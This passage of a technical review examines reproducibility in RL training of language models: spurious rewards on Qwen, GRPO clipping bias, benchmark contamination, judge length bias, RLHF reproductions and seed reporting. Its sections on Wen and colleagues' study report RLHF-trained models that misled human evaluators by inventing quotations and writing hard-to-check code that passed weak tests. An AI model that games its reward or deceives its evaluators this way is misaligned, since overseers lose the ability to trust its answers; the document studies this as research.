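One explanation for the Qwen results is that RL brings out a skill the model learned in pretraining. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it also wrote what it expected the output to be. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

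Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers that contained code to about 90% or more. On average across these rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from prose to code.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers also increased the use of code directly, by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. A change that makes code more common can therefore help one model and harm another, even within the Qwen family.

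In the opposite test, the reward required answers without Python. The format reward then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on AMC and AIME, so code cannot fully explain the gains. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also reduces repetition, and that many wrong labels are close to the right answer and so reward reasoning that is mostly sound.

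The correct-answer reward still raised scores without code. In ordinary training with that reward, the model used code more at first, then less as its prose answers became more accurate. This suggests that the reward taught the model more than a preference for code.

### A bias in GRPO

None of this explains how a random reward could favour one kind of answer. If the reward is a coin flip, good and bad answers are equally likely to have a positive advantage, so the average update should be zero.

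Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested four RL algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. RLOO and REBEL follow the expected reward more directly, while PPO and GRPO use clipping. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. With GRPO, it rose for one training seed and fell for another.

They also tested the algorithms without a language model, using a two-armed bandit problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. If both options pay out half the time, an agent that starts out choosing one more often has no reason to change its behaviour. REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm without clipping, showed no preference between two equally good options, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option the agent was more likely to choose at the start.

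Shao and colleagues trace such a drift to clipping. The clip range is usually 20% on either side of a token's old probability. Above the range, clipping removes the upward pushes from positive advantages but keeps the downward pushes from negative ones. Below the range, it removes the downward pushes and keeps the upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only bias it upward. Tokens that the model already favours may therefore become even more likely. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* offered this as a conjecture, and the revised abstract from February 2026 presents it as the explanation.

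The evidence from training runs is contradictory. Shao and colleagues found gains of 15 to 20 points with clipping, even when each answer had only a 0.1% chance of a reward. They found no reliable gain without clipping, though some runs improved a lot. Two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, so those comparisons are less informative.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model several times with random rewards and found almost the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the training signal was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped part. This does not rule out an effect from clipping, because the calculation ignores direction. Over hundreds of updates, large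 contributions in random directions partly cancel, while small ones in the same direction add up.

Run-to-run variance may explain some of the disagreement. Even when the average update is zero, a single run trained on noise can drift towards better or worse behaviour. With a few seeds per setting, one team could see mostly gains and another mostly losses. The bandit result is good evidence that GRPO can favour likely choices, but it does not show how much of the MATH-500 gain comes from that bias.

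Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how many answers in a group are already correct. If n of G answers are correct, the correct-answer reward gives them a total advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, this is 4.0 if eight are correct and 0.9 if 15 are. Random rewards lose all of it on average. The paper concludes that strong models are more likely to improve because they lose less, but the formula shows only that they have less to lose. Correct answers get no net advantage from random rewards on average, whatever the value of n, so the formula may explain why strong models are steadier but not why they improve.

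### Benchmark problems seen in pretraining

Random rewards might also help a model recall answers it has already seen. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models the first part of a benchmark problem and asking them to complete it. A model that has never seen the problem should rarely reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows how often three models did so when given the first 60% of each problem.

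| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, but to 2% of problems on the newly released LiveMathBench. Some endings are easy to guess, but guessing cannot account for the gap between Qwen and Llama, which completed 17.8% of MATH-500 problems when given 80% of the text. These results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the older problems.

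It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, called RandomCalculation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, separately for five-step and ten-step calculations. Because exact answers were rare, the correct reward gave partial credit:

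reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the right answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 200, an answer of 200.1 scores about 0.95 and an answer of 210 scores about 0.48.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it had made before training. With random or wrong-answer rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded as the calculations grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding any incorrect answer quickly ruined performance. The experiment is evidence that correct rewards improve performance on problems the model cannot have memorised.

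Wu and colleagues conclude that the MATH-500 gains come from contamination rather than mathematical ability. But RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in content as well as novelty. Its problems are long sums with awkward decimals, and the model becomes less accurate on them as the number of steps grows. Random rewards might fail there because the model is weak at such sums, even if they would work on new problems that suit its skills.

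The paper also finds that answers before and after random-reward training were much more similar on MATH-500 (a similarity score of 0.60) than on RandomCalculation (about 0.25). Memorised answers could cause this, but so could the different type of problem. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for circuits that retrieve memorised answers, but it treats questions that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked. A model can also improve on a question because it has learned to reason better, so the paper assumes part of what it concludes.

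Chen and colleagues argue against contamination as the explanation because random rewards also helped a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before training collapsed, and by a similar amount with clipping. This shows that such gains are not unique to Qwen, but it does not rule out contamination, because the paper also reports signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the model's base and its teacher.

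### Tasks the model can already do

A more direct test needs a task that is new to the model but suits its abilities. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures ability by pass@k and calls a high pass@k strong model–task alignment. A model with a high pass@k can already find a correct answer in a few attempts, so training may only need to make that answer more common.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and several kinds of logic problem. Two of the sets, Operation and Counterfactual, come from KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Both models had high pass@k on these two sets, and partial-prompt tests showed no sign that the problems were in either model's training data.

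| Model and task | Alignment | Before RL | Correct reward | Random reward | Wrong-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong, probably seen | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong, unseen | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong, unseen | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
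| Llama, Operation | strong, unseen | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | strong, unseen | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The Operation results are the best evidence that random rewards can raise scores without contamination. Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on problems it had apparently never seen. They also seem to have helped Llama, which they harmed in mathematics, so the difference between the families depends partly on the task. Llama's gain of 8.8 points is less certain. Scores on this test move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions. With that many questions, the gain is only about two standard errors, before allowing for variation between training seeds.

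The rest of the table fits this pattern less well. The wrong-answer reward lowered both models' scores on Counterfactual despite strong alignment, and the random reward raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points despite weak alignment. Pass@k is also a matter of degree, and guessing can inflate it. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

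*Mirage or Method?* found the same general pattern for three other surprising claims:

- **One training example.** After training on a single selected problem, Qwen scored 65.2% on MATH-500, compared with 71.0% after training on the full set. Two randomly chosen examples did almost as well, at 58.7% and 63.0%. On SynLogic, no single example produced a clear gain.
- **Learning only from wrong answers.** Qwen reached 68.7% on MATH-500 when training ignored its correct answers. On SynLogic, this gave no improvement, while learning only from correct answers raised the score from 1.5% to 24.8%.
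- **Majority votes on the test questions.** TTRL added 28.4 points for Qwen and 23.2 for Llama on Operation, but almost nothing on SynLogic. It also added 8.7 points for Llama on MATH-500, which the paper classes as weak alignment.

Standard RL with correct rewards improved both models on every task, although some of Llama's gains were tiny. On SynLogic, it raised Qwen's score by 41 points and Llama's by 20, far more than any of the shortcuts did. This is good evidence that RLVR can teach models from more than one family to solve problems they could rarely solve before.

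Pretrained skills, GRPO's bias and memorization can each be part of the explanation. Clipping may strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, which on MATH-500 could include both writing code and recalling answers. The Operation result shows that memorized test problems are not the only cause.

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families and adding uninformative rewards as a control. If a new reward adds 15 points and a random one adds 10 on the same model and benchmark, only 5 points depend on what the new reward measures. Training on random rewards can raise or lower the score, so the control needs several seeds.

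### Length, style and the choice of judge

RLHF benchmarks often use a language model as a judge. It compares two answers to the same prompt, one from the new model and one from a baseline, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the new model's answer. If the judge tends to pick answers with greater length, confident wording or tidy lists, training can raise the win rate without making the answers more useful.

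Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If RLHF makes the model's answers longer than the baseline's on 90% of prompts but no better, its win rate will be

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

With 800 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points, so this false gain would be more than four standard errors above 50%. More prompts or training seeds would only make it look more certain, because every comparison has the same bias.

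If human raters often chose the longer answer, the reward model can favor longer answers, as the judge does, and RL will then lengthen the answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward during RLHF. They also found that training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the SFT models. A length-only reward is a useful control, like a random reward in RLVR.

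Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A makes answers longer but no better, as above, and method B makes them slightly better without changing their length, so any judge prefers B's answers 54% of the time. The first judge puts A ahead, by 58% to 54%. A second judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers only 45% of the time gives A a win rate of 46%, which puts B ahead. Both of A's win rates reflect the judge's preference about length as well as the quality of the answers.

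Researchers can look for a length effect by splitting the comparisons according to which model's answer is longer. Suppose the new model's answer is longer on 70% of prompts, and it wins 62% of those but only 42% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 56%. If its answer were longer on half the prompts and the two rates didn't change, its win rate would be 52%, so two-thirds of its lead over 50% is associated with length.

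Such a correction can also remove a real improvement, since some answers are longer because they include something the user needs. Researchers can also ask the baseline model for longer answers and repeat the comparison. If the new model's lead disappears, a change of prompt could have achieved the same win rate without RLHF. Blind human ratings of a sample can help show whether the longer answers are better, but raters may also favour length, so they need instructions about what counts as padding.

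## Attempts to reproduce individual RLHF studies

A mistake in SFT, the reward model or RL can change the result of an RLHF study. Two reproductions of early OpenAI studies mostly succeeded. A third project re-examined a study that had reported harm from RLHF, and found faults in the setup that put much of the evidence in doubt.

### OpenAI's summarisation study

In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt this pipeline with new code and different base models, the Pythia family, but kept the original datasets. They chose summarisation because summaries are short and their errors are fairly easy to spot.

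OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for each stage, but Huang and colleagues used one for all three stages and all three model sizes, so they could not pick a lucky setting. They trained every size with four seeds and released all the checkpoints, including the failures. Each seed had its own SFT model and reward model, so the spread between seeds includes differences between reward models as well as between RL runs.

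| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on human preferences, Reddit posts | 62.8 ± 0.2% | 66.9 ± 0.3% | 68.9 ± 0.4% |
| The same, news articles | 62.7 ± 1.3% | 66.5 ± 1.0% | 68.6 ± 0.3% |
| Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |
| RL runs that failed | 2 of 4 | none reported | none reported |

The accuracy figures are means and standard deviations over the four seeds. Even the smallest gain from one model size to the next on Reddit posts, from 66.9% to 68.9%, is about eight standard errors, so seed variance does not explain the improvement with size. The reward models were almost as accurate on news articles, although their training data contained none.

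Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare the final models' summaries with ones written by people. It chose the best 6.9B model's summaries nearly 80% of the time, and the win rate rose with model size, as in OpenAI's study. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat a 1.3B checkpoint that OpenAI had released, but the comparison is uneven because they are about two and five times its size.

RL made the summaries longer, which could have raised the win rate by itself. Huang and colleagues therefore compared summaries of similar relative length, and the RL-trained models beat the SFT models at every length. The gain from RL held with a new codebase, new base models, new seeds and a control for length. The main weakness is that GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, whereas OpenAI's study used human raters.

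### Implementation details that affected the result

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that a reader of the original paper could easily miss. Several concern the special token that marks the end of a text. The reward model learns to score a summary only at this token, so its output at any earlier position has no meaning. In one example, the model gave the correct score of 0.65 at this token, but its output was 0.24 at the previous token and −4.87 at the first. Code that read the score from the wrong position would train the model on meaningless scores without raising an error.

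Many programmers also use the end token as padding, to fill short texts to a fixed length. Training software ignores padding, so a model trained this way never learns to stop writing. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens for the two purposes. During RL, they also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that did not end within 53 tokens. This made every reward meaningful and encouraged short summaries.

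If a post exceeded 512 tokens, the software removed its last paragraph instead of cutting the post off mid-sentence. In one example, this shortened a post from 519 tokens to 449.

Another detail was turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Before the first update, PPO's ratio of new to old token probabilities should be exactly 1. With dropout, two passes through the same model give different probabilities, so the ratio and the penalty for drifting from the SFT model are both wrong from the start.

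Huang and colleagues trained models with and without reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but the two versions did about equally well at equal lengths.

### Two failed runs with high rewards

Two of the four 1B runs failed in a way that the training objective did not reveal. The objective for a summary y of a post x was

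R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × KL

Here r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the model has moved from its SFT starting point, and β was 0.05. In the failed runs, KL reached about 50 and 85, which lowered their total reward by about 2.5 and 4.3 points. Their total rewards were still higher than the other runs' because the reward model's scores more than offset the penalty.

GPT-3.5 preferred the two failed models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The models had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". One of them had the highest training reward of the four seeds, so a team that selected by training reward would have chosen it. Selecting by win rate would have avoided both, but a paper that reported only the best seed would not have shown that the recipe failed on two of the four seeds.

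Raw rewards are also hard to compare between seeds. Across the four 2.8B reward models, the average score on the validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, although their accuracies differed by only a fraction of a percentage point. One reward model may give higher scores overall than another, so the run with the highest reward may not be the one that did best on its own reward model's scale.

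The results also suggest that small models are more likely to fail, but the evidence is limited. If all sizes were equally prone to failure and two of the 12 runs failed, both failures would be among the four 1B runs about 9% of the time. Using a single learning rate for all sizes is another possible cause, since a rate that suits a 6.9B model may not suit a 1B model. Even with a true failure rate of one in three at 6.9B, four seeds would include no failures 20% of the time.

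### OpenAI's 2019 learning curves

An earlier project, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), reproduced a 2019 OpenAI study that trained GPT-2 models to continue a text in a positive or a descriptive style. The new code produced learning curves nearly identical to those of the original code. Shengyi Huang is the first author of both reproductions, so they don't come from independent teams.

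Much of the work was getting the original code to run. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so the team substituted similar datasets. The code also needed eight GPUs of an older type with enough memory, and only one cloud provider offered them.

The new code at first behaved differently from the old because of Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights. Adam divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes plus a small number ε, which prevents division by something close to zero. The software library TensorFlow, which OpenAI used, adds a constant ε. PyTorch, which most researchers now use, in effect adds

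ε × √(1 − β₂^t)

where t is the number of updates so far and β₂ is usually 0.999. At the first update this is only about 3% of ε, so the same setting produces larger steps early in training. In the first two epochs, the model trained with PyTorch's Adam moved about six times as far from its starting point, and PPO's clipping took effect 4.4 times as often. The effect on final performance was small for the smallest GPT-2 model but larger for GPT-2 XL. In one seed, the KL distance reached 17.5, when the target was 6. After the team rewrote Adam in the TensorFlow style, these measurements closely matched the original.

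The project did not reproduce the 2019 study's summarisation results. One run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, and training was brittle. The reward rose, but the model did not learn the behaviour OpenAI had described, summarising mostly by copying well-chosen sentences. There were too few attempts to show that the original result was wrong. Huang and colleagues later succeeded with OpenAI's 2020 study, but that study used a different preference dataset and newer code.

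### A study of misled evaluators

Reports that RLHF causes harm need checking too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether a standard RLHF pipeline unintentionally makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. Earlier studies had deliberately prompted or trained models to deceive.

Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on this task with PPO, using two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

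The second task was to write programs for problems from the benchmark APPS. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated what human evaluators did. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

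Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers to the reading questions and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program. They did not know which model had produced the output. In all three settings, they approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

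| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, about 100 in each setting. If the judgements are independent, each increase has a standard error of about 7 points, so the increases are 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors. The researchers also tested whether individual evaluators made more errors on the RLHF model's answers, and got p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. Noise among the evaluators is therefore unlikely to explain the increases. However, the paper appears to cover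 only one RLHF model per setting, so the variation between training seeds is unknown.

The RLHF models' outputs showed how people might have been misled. On QuALITY, the model invented quotations and statistics that sounded authoritative. The generated programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote despite being wrong.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the work of Wen and colleagues. They first ran the original code for QuALITY with the Chatbot Arena reward model and found the same pattern, with the proxy reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly.

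In each run, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The SFT checkpoint that Wen and colleagues released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A model that always gives the same letter scores 50% if the right answers are evenly divided between A and B.

The code may explain why, because it cut every story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2's 4,096-token limit accounts for only part of the cut. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. It answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full story, so its judgements were probably fairly reliable.

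These figures imply a rough ceiling on accuracy. If a model answered all the answerable validation questions correctly and guessed the rest, it would score

13.6% + 86.4% × 1/2 = 57%

A model could do somewhat better by favoring plausible-sounding answers, but RLHF had little room to raise accuracy above its starting value of about 52%. The experiment's design therefore made it almost inevitable that the study would find no improvement in correctness.

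The reward models had even less information. During RL, they received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the story. Neither could check whether a quotation was real, so an invented quotation could receive as much reward as a genuine one. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the policy could increase its reward mainly by writing more persuasively.

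Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions these features of the setup. That is slightly too strong, because a table in Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story. Most readers would not have realized from the table that the reward models lacked the story, though, because it also omits the story from the inputs to the model being trained, which did receive a shortened version. A reader could easily assume both omissions were for brevity.

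### Results after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues made three main changes to the experiment:

- They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
- They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read long enough texts.
- They had the policy reason before it answered, and rewrote the prompts. The new prompts told both models that a checker would mark which quotations really came from the story.

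A second version kept the new model and prompts but restored the shortened stories and the reward model without a story.

| Experiment | Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | original | shortened for the policy, absent for the reward model | about 52% → about 50% |
| Chandna and colleagues, repaired | new | complete for both | 49% → 72% |
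| Chandna and colleagues, faults restored | new | shortened for the policy, absent for the reward model | ended little above 50% |

In the repaired version, the proxy reward and accuracy rose together. The second and third rows are the clearest comparison because they differ only in access to the story. Restoring the faults removed most of the improvement, about 20 points.

The table gives less support to Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the two faults entirely explain the reward hacking in the original experiment. The run in the third row had both faults again, yet accuracy did not fall as the proxy reward rose. Something about the new model or prompts had already removed that pattern, but the re-examination does not show which was responsible, since the team lacked the resources for the extra run.

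The two papers also use different standards. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the proxy reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that the proxy reward improve much more than correctness. A run in which the reward rose and accuracy stayed near 50% would support the hypothesis but would not count as reward hacking by Chandna and colleagues' standard.

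The 23-point gain in the repaired experiment starts from 49%, about what guessing would score, even though the model now had the whole story. Chandna and colleagues attribute this low start to limited work on the SFT stage. A better SFT model would probably have started higher and gained less from RL. A training curve in their appendix starts even lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%. Because the questions had two options, 36% suggests that many answers were missing or unreadable, and the curve's early dip coincides with answers that hit the length limit. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the required form. The final score of 72% is more informative than the gain, because it is well above what the model could score by guessing or from the shortened stories.

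### The original team's response

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement included in the December 2025 forum version of Chandna and colleagues' re-examination. They describe their experiment as a model organism, a system built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. The flaws in the reward models were part of that design. They had not prompted the model to deceive or rewarded deception directly, and they argue that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting deception intentional.

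Wen and colleagues also defend the setup as realistic. Common RL software shortens long inputs, and many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. Leaving the story out of the reward model's input imitates people without time to check a long article. The team accepts that intention is a matter of degree, but stands by its claim that the deception was unintended.

The argument about time fits this experiment badly, though it is reasonable in general. The evaluators in the study had the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to stand in for. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier work cited by Wen and colleagues had other aids, such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations. The shortened stories are even harder to defend as a way of representing human supervision, because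 they affected the model being trained and not its judge.

How far the result applies matters more than whether the deception was "unintended". The original paper presents the result as evidence about a standard RLHF pipeline. The re-examination supports the narrower conclusion that RLHF can make a model more misleading when neither the model nor its reward model has the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This can happen in practice, for example when a user asks about a document too long for the model to read in full.

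A faulty setup can thus exaggerate the harm from RLHF, just as the bugs in SFT software exaggerated the benefit of mixed-policy methods. Researchers may also be slower to notice this kind of fault, because accuracy that stays at 50% looks like a successful result if they expect RLHF to improve persuasion without improving correctness. A developer who wants a better model would probably see that result and look for a bug.

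### What the re-examination leaves open

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings. They did not retrain the task-specific reward model, but its input had the same gap, and there is little reason to expect a different outcome.

They also ran few experiments, because each needed eight large GPUs for about three days. Ordinary run-to-run variance is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points between two single runs, which would be almost three standard errors even if the run-to-run standard deviation were 5 points. An occasional collapse, like those in Huang and colleagues' 1B runs, is harder to rule out.

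The largest gap is that no human study has measured whether the repaired model's wrong answers are more convincing than they were before RL. RLHF may have made the model both more accurate and more persuasive when wrong. Suppose people accepted 70% of the repaired model's wrong answers, as they did with the original RLHF model. With 28% of answers wrong, they would be misled on about 20% of questions, compared with about 22% before RLHF and 35% after it in the original experiment. The repaired model would then mislead people slightly less often than the model did before RLHF, even though its errors were as convincing as the original RLHF model's.

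Evaluators did accept more of the wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, and the re-examination does not overturn that result. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

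The programming result has held up better. The study's code cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program, so it carried information about correctness. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if the cuts explained most of the effect, but this is their judgement, as they did not repeat the training. The original evidence is also weaker for this result, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

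### When a higher reward means a more accurate model

A simple calculation shows how the proxy reward can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. For each question it writes two answers, and the reward model picks the one with the higher score. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference. If only one is right, which happens half the time, let a be the chance that the reward model picks it. The accuracy of the chosen answers is then

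1/4 + a/2

If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, a reward model can raise its accuracy by choosing the higher-scoring of two sampled answers. Accuracy rises to 70% if the reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one 90% of the time, and to 60% if it does so 70% of the time. If it does so only 50% of the time, which is chance, accuracy stays at 50%. In all three cases, the average reward rises by about 0.56 standard deviations if the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. RL repeats this kind of selection many times, and the reward curve alone does not show which case applies.

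Wen and colleagues' control experiment fits this account. When they rewarded the model for correct answers, accuracy rose on both tasks, and the model misled people far less often than the models trained on the proxy rewards. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something useful from them when the reward depended on correctness.

A reward model needs all the relevant information, but having it does not guarantee accurate scores. In Huang and colleagues' failed runs, the reward model received the whole summary and the whole post, except occasionally the post's final paragraph. It still gave high scores to text without spaces, presumably because its training data contained nothing similar. The two easiest tests in the programming task are also an imperfect reward, because they detect some errors and miss others. People's verdicts on the programs correlated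 more strongly with those two tests (0.59) than with the full set (0.49), so a program could satisfy both the reward and the evaluators while still being wrong.

Researchers can check for the first problem before RL begins by giving the reward model pairs of right and wrong answers, in exactly the format it will receive during training, and counting how often it scores the right one higher. The second problem appears only during training, so detecting it requires regularly testing the policy against known answers or an independent judge. On QuALITY, simply counting how often the SFT checkpoint answered A or B would have shown that something was wrong before RL began.

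## Unreported runs and what papers disclose

Unpublished training runs usually leave no public record for outsiders to count, so the evidence for selective reporting is indirect. It comes from seed information in papers, comparisons of a paper's main reported run with repeats of it, and rare cases in which an outsider saw the unpublished attempts.

### How many runs papers report

In deep RL, papers rarely used more than five runs, and two of the seven that Henderson and colleagues listed averaged only their best. For language models, Verma asserts that papers from late 2025 report GRPO results from single seeds and that attempts to reproduce them repeatedly fail, but gives no count of either. Three papers from 2026 show how teams that do repeat their runs spend the extra computation:

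- Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, introduce Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to correct answers that use an uncommon method. In their main experiment they trained four methods and repeated two of them, Cue-GRPO and ordinary GRPO, with three seeds.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaC-GRPO*, train a model to solve pictures of Sudoku puzzles, choosing puzzles of a difficulty that it solves 30 to 80% of the time. They compared six training methods and repeated two, again their own and GRPO.
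- *DyJR* (2026) introduces a method that keeps recent correct answers and discourages the model from making them much less likely. Four of the six trained methods in its main comparison have three runs each.

These papers are not a random sample and are probably more careful than most. Even so, many of the rival methods were run only once, as were the ablations (tests that remove or change one component) in Cao and colleagues' paper and in *DyJR*. A claim about why a method works therefore often has less support than the claim that it works.

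### Headline runs and their repeats

When a paper reports the results of its repeat runs, readers can check whether the headline run was typical. Cao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 90 AIME problems, with 256 answers per problem. Their headline results come from seed 42, and a separate table gives the results for the other two seeds.

| Seed | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Pass@1, GRPO | Difference | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO | Pass@256, GRPO | Difference |
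|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (headline) | 8.6 | 7.6 | +1.0 | 52.2 | 47.8 | +4.4 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | −0.1 | 46.7 | 43.3 | +3.4 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | −0.5 | 46.7 | 44.4 | +2.3 |

On the seed used for the headline result, Cue-GRPO had its best pass@1 score of the three seeds and GRPO had its worst. Averaged over all three seeds, the two methods differ by 0.1 points, so the results show no sign of an improvement in single-answer accuracy.

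Cao and colleagues tested the headline seed's gain for significance by counting the correct answers to each problem. Out of 256 answers per problem, Cue-GRPO produced an average of 2.5 more correct ones than GRPO (95% interval 1.1 to 4.1), which is the same one-point gain in pass@1. The interval excludes zero, but the test compared only that pair of checkpoints, and the gain did not recur in the next two pairs.

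Cue-GRPO's lead at pass@256 is more consistent, at four, three and two extra problems out of 90 across the three seeds. In a t-test that pairs the runs by seed, the mean lead is 5.2 standard errors, above the threshold of 4.30 for three pairs. In an unpaired test it is only 1.5, because both methods happened to do best with seed 42. The paired result is hard to trust, since sharing a seed may not make two RL runs alike. A single pair of runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds some support, with Cue-GRPO again ahead by three problems.

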